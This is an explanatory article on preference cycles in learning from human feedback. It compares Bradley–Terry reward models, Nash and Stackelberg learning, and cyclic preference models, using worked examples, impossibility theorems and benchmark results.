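Suppose raters prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 60–40. This cycle can arise even if every rater is consistent. For example, 80% of raters could divide equally among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and the other 20% equally among the three reverse rankings. When a developer fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to their labels, training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair has the same number of labels, each answer wins 60% of its comparisons against one rival and 40% against the other, which is half overall. Equal scores predict exactly that number of wins, so the fitted model predicts an even split on every pair.

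With uneven sampling, one answer comes out ahead. Which answer wins depends on which comparisons the dataset contains, as Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*. The table shows the calculation for the 60–40 cycle.

| Share of labels on A–B, B–C and C–A | Order of scores | Prediction for the neglected pair |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | All tied | – |
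| 40%, 40%, 20% | A, B, C | 55% prefer A to C |
| 50%, 50%, none | A, B, C | 69% prefer A to C |
| None, 50%, 50% | B, C, A | 69% prefer B to A |
| 50%, none, 50% | C, A, B | 69% prefer C to B |

In the last four rows, the true figure for the neglected pair is 40%. The answer that ranks first is always the one whose only defeat is missing or under-represented.

This can happen even if nobody chooses the pairs badly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, if labels are unlimited and each answer can take any score, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by a version of the Borda count, which is the average share of raters who prefer an answer to a random one from the same source. Suppose a language model writes B half of the time, and A and C a quarter of the time each. A is then often compared with B, which it beats, so A averages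 52.5%, against 50% for B and 47.5% for C. The pairs occur in the proportions shown in the table's second row. Adding a paraphrase of B to an evenly sampled list of A, B and C has the same effect, although it changes nobody's preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but the developer must still decide when two answers count as close.

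Small differences in score can have large effects on the chatbot. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(k × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where a larger k means a weaker penalty. In the example, A, B and C score about 0.1, 0 and −0.1. A chatbot that originally wrote them 25%, 50% and 25% of the time would write A 54% of the time at k = 10 and 99% at k = 50, even though 60% of raters prefer C to A.

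Halpern and colleagues add that many developers replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before training. This hides how close the votes were. In the second row of the table, it would raise the predicted share for A over C from 55% to 74%.

### When can a reward model fit?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, count a reward model as fitting if it gives the majority's choice in every pair the higher score, even if it gets the size of the majority wrong. They show that, when there are no ties, such a model exists if and only if there is no majority cycle. Without cycles or ties, the majority preferences form a ranking, and any scores that decrease down the ranking will fit.

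Removing cycles from a dataset does not guarantee that training will find a reward model that follows the majority, even though one exists. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two raters hold the ranking ABC and three hold CAB. C beats both A and B by 3–2, so it is the Condorcet winner and there is no cycle. But A wins seven of its ten comparisons and C wins six, so Bradley–Terry training on all the labels puts A first.

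#### The impossibility theorem

Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. For n answers to one prompt and at least three raters, the chance of a cycle is at least

1 − c₁·exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Each rater independently draws a strict ranking. One version of the theorem assumes impartial culture. The other uses the Luce model, in which a rater builds a ranking from the top, each time picking one of the remaining answers with a probability proportional to its weight. Better answers have larger weights, but all the weights must stay within fixed limits as the number of answers grows.

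The exponential arises because the answers can be split into non-overlapping groups of three, and in both models a rater's order within one group is independent of their order within any other. Each group is therefore a separate chance for a cycle. With three raters under impartial culture, that chance is 5.6%. A hundred answers make 33 groups, and the chance that none of them contains a cycle is 15%. With 300 answers, it is 0.3%. The true chance is much lower, because this calculation ignores every triple that spans two or three groups.

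The theorem does not cover dependent raters. If all raters hold the same ranking, for example, they never produce a cycle. Liu and colleagues allow some dependence only in a separate result about Condorcet winners. There, a minority of raters may hold any rankings, even coordinated ones, as long as they are independent of the other raters' rankings. In a panel of 101, up to 49 raters could coordinate in this way, and the chance of a Condorcet winner would still tend to zero as answers were added.

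Liu and colleagues' own model gives a reason to doubt their conclusion that chatbots trained with reward models will fail to represent human preferences. Under the Luce model, a rater prefers one answer to another with a probability equal to the first answer's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so a perfect reward model always exists for the population from which the raters come. The cycles in the theorem arise by chance when a limited panel judges a long list. With three answers whose weights are 4, 2 and 1, three raters produce a cycle 2.5% of the time, but a thousand raters almost never do. The theorem is good evidence that no scores can match every majority verdict of a small panel, but not that the wider population has cyclic preferences, as a population divided into three blocs might.

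#### Cycles below the best answer

A cycle in a long list of answers also need not affect the choice of the best one. If there is a Condorcet winner, a reward model can rank it first, however it ranks the rest.

The chance of a Condorcet winner tends to zero as answers are added, but much more slowly than the chance of avoiding all cycles. Liu and colleagues show that the rates Sauermann found for equally good answers also hold in the Luce model, apart from logarithmic factors. With three raters and a hundred equally good answers, a cycle is practically certain, but there is a Condorcet winner about a quarter of the time.

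Liu and colleagues also prove that, without ties, answers always fall into ordered tiers. Each tier is either a single answer or a set whose members form a cycle, and every answer beats all those in lower tiers. Scores can follow the order of the tiers, so errors are unavoidable only within a tier. If a developer wants the chatbot to give the best answer, only cycles in the top tier matter. Most preference datasets also have only two to four answers per prompt, far fewer than the long lists in the theorem.

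### Nash learning

The main alternative to a reward model is Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced. It treats training as a game between two chatbots that answer the same prompt. Each chatbot's score is the share of raters who prefer its answer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which each chatbot uses a strategy that no other strategy beats on average. That strategy may be a mixture of answers.

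In the 60–40 cycle, suppose a chatbot gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Raters prefer its answers to a rival that always gives A with probability

0.5 + 0.1(c − b).

The figures against B and C are 0.5 + 0.1(a − c) and 0.5 + 0.1(b − a). The three differences sum to zero, so unless all are zero, at least one rival wins more than half the time. The only way to prevent this is to give each answer a third of the time. Unlike the reward model's scores, this result does not depend on how often each pair appears in the data, as long as there are enough labels to estimate all three majorities.

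The methods differ more clearly when the blocs are unequal. Suppose again that 45% of raters hold the ranking ABC, 30% BCA and 25% CAB. A then beats B by 70–30, B beats C by 75–25 and C beats A by 55–45. The table shows what a fully trained chatbot would do if training included no penalty for moving away from its original behaviour.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, equal labels on all pairs | 100% | 0% | 0% |
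| Reward model, no labels on A–B | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nash learning | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Stackelberg learning, first answer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Stackelberg learning, second answer | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In a cycle of three, the Nash probability of each answer is proportional to the margin between the other two. C is the favourite of the smallest bloc but has a probability of 40%, because it is the only answer that beats A.

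Halpern and colleagues note that, for a single prompt with a fixed list of answers and no penalty, the Nash solution is the same as a maximal lottery, the method Khalaf and colleagues used to rank models. Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries and Peter Fishburn developed the theory. If an exact copy of B were added, B and its copy would share the probability B had alone. Under a reward model, adding the copy can change the winner. Near-copies can still affect the lottery, however slightly they differ.

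Nash learning, which Liu and colleagues present as a way to preserve minority preferences, does so only when there is no Condorcet winner. If one answer beats every other by 51–49, the Nash solution is to give that answer every time, and the 49% who disagree have no influence. The solution is a mixture of answers only when the disagreement forms a cycle at the top.

A separate argument for Nash learning concerns raters' average satisfaction. Suppose each rater gets a hidden amount of satisfaction from each answer and is more likely to choose the more satisfying one when the difference is large. Labels don't reveal these amounts, so any method can end up with less average satisfaction than the best possible policy. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Gölz and colleagues that Nash learning has, to a close approximation, the smallest worst-case loss of any method that uses only anonymous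 pairwise labels. When raters' choices are very sensitive to differences in satisfaction, the ratio of the best possible average satisfaction to the actual average can be at least about twice as large with a reward model as with Nash learning. These results cover the worst case, and typical losses may differ much less.

#### Answering in turns

Under a mixed solution, a chatbot may give the same user different answers to the same question, which Pásztor and colleagues consider undesirable where consistency matters. In their alternative, Stackelberg learning, one model (the leader) answers first, and a second (the follower) reads that answer and tries to improve on it. In a cycle of three, the follower always has an answer that beats the leader's, so the leader does best with the answer that loses by the smallest margin. With the unequal blocs, that is A, which loses 55–45.

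This arrangement suits a user who can ask for another answer. Suppose the three blocs are equal and a user likes A best. With Nash learning, the chance that the user has seen A is 56% after two answers and 70% after three. With Stackelberg learning, the follower gives each answer in the cycle in turn, so the chances are 67% and 100%.

Pásztor and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and compared answers using a preference model based on HelpSteer2's human ratings. The Stackelberg model's first answers beat the original model's 73% of the time and were level with those from Nash learning. Its second answers beat its first 60.5% of the time. The experiment doesn't show that cycles caused this gain, because ordinary improvement and a 60–40 cycle would produce similar figures. With an 8-billion-parameter model, second answers raised the length-adjusted win rate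 on AlpacaEval from 35% to 45% but lowered accuracy on a test of following precise instructions from 72% to 62%.

### Models that can represent a cycle

Nash and Stackelberg learning both need a model that predicts the preference between any two answers. The model can read both answers together, but comparing every pair in a long list then takes many runs. Zhang and colleagues instead run the model once per answer and represent each answer as a vector. In the simplest version, each answer is a point on a circle, and the log-odds that raters prefer one answer to another are a constant times the sine of the angle between them. Three evenly spaced points form a cycle, and a constant of about 0.47 makes each majority 60–40.

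The new model predicted every label in the constructed cyclic datasets, while Bradley–Terry models predicted 50% to 63%. Scores can match at most two of the three preferences in any cycle, so the Bradley–Terry models could not have done much better. The new model also improved results on RewardBench, from 74.9% to 82.3% for a model with 2 billion parameters and from 90.6% to 91.9% for one with 8 billion. But RewardBench has one correct choice per pair, so the improvement is not evidence that human preferences contain cycles.

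The benefit to chatbots is less clear. After the last round of training, chatbots that learned from the new model had higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval than those that learned from Bradley–Terry scores. But their answers were also longer, and their win rates were lower in all four comparisons once adjusted for length.

The circle has a further limitation. An answer that beats all three members of a cycle would have to lie less than half a turn ahead of each of them, which is impossible when they surround the circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer vectors do not fully solve this. For any fixed length, some cycle leaves no room for an answer that beats all its members. Their solution is to add an ordinary score to the vector model:

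log-odds of A over B = (score of A − score of B) + cyclic term.

This resembles the split of the margins into transitive and cyclic parts. A high enough score puts one answer ahead of all the others, whatever cycle they form. In a test with constructed data, three answers formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75% as the models learned to recognise the best answer while still guessing among the other three. It then approached 100% as they learned the cycle. The combined model learned to recognise the best answer faster than the earlier model did. A model that uses only scores can match at most five of the six preferences, or 83%.

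On RewardBench 2, which mostly asks a model to pick the best of four answers, the combined model scored 57.6% with 2 billion parameters and 71.0% with 8 billion, which were 1.23 and 0.85 percentage points above the best alternatives. Huang and colleagues also trained chatbots with the combined model, using a schedule that emphasises the transitive part at first and gives the cyclic part more weight later. One of these chatbots had a win rate of 46.8% on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult prompts. Chatbots trained without the schedule had win rates of 42.1% with Zhang and colleagues' model and 40.9% with Bradley–Terry.

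The benchmark gains are small compared with the effects of other design choices. When Huang and colleagues removed a constraint on the vectors, one 8-billion-parameter version scored 71.25%, higher than any of their complete models. They emphasise better results on questions with several equally good answers, but the larger model's improvement over Bradley–Terry on these, from 73.53% to 74.51%, would correspond to one item out of 102.

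A large cyclic term also does not by itself show that raters' preferences are cyclic. The theory requires the vectors to average to zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic term may therefore contain some transitive information.

### Should developers remove cycles or keep them?

Halpern and colleagues distinguish two views of disagreement among raters. In the first, raters make noisy observations of a common truth, so conflicting labels are errors. In the second, conflicting labels reflect different values that a chatbot ought to take into account. Filters like those of Skywork and ELSPR fit the first view, whereas Nash learning can retain a cycle that comes from differing values.

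The case for removing cycles is strongest when each pair has few labels, because many cycles are then sampling accidents. Suppose a population's majorities follow the order A, B, C, but a small sample favours A over B, B over C and C over A by 2–1 each. Nash learning would then give all three answers equally often, including C, which the population likes least. A reward model has an advantage here because its scores cannot represent a cycle, and it can combine evidence from many pairs and prompts, which helps to average out such accidents.

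With the three unequal blocs, a filter that deleted the labels for C over A would remove a real preference held by 55% of raters. Halpern and colleagues describe how to keep such a cycle without giving up scores, by training several reward models whose combined preferences match those of the raters. Here, three reward models with weights of 45%, 30% and 25% would reproduce the cycle exactly. The chatbot could then offer several answers or use the reward model that best matched the user.

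The way raters are correlated helps in choosing between these approaches. If their errors are independent, a second panel should seldom repeat a cycle, and adding raters should make it disappear. That would favour filtering or an ordinary reward model. If the cycle comes from blocs with different values, it should recur in new panels drawn from the same population. Raters who label all three pairs should mostly be individually consistent, with rankings that cluster around ABC, BCA and CAB. That would favour Nash learning or several reward models.

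Neither approach handles shared errors on single pairs well. These errors recur in new panels, so a developer could mistake them for a conflict of values. In the earlier unanimous cycle, AI judges preferred A to B and B to C for accuracy, but C to A for length. Nash learning would give C, the least accurate answer, a third of the time, and a reward model trained equally on all pairs would score the three answers the same. No combination of reward models could reproduce these labels, because consistent preferences cannot form a unanimous cycle. Filtering would help only if it happened to remove the incorrect label, C over A. The developer would do better to find the bias and correct the labels before training.
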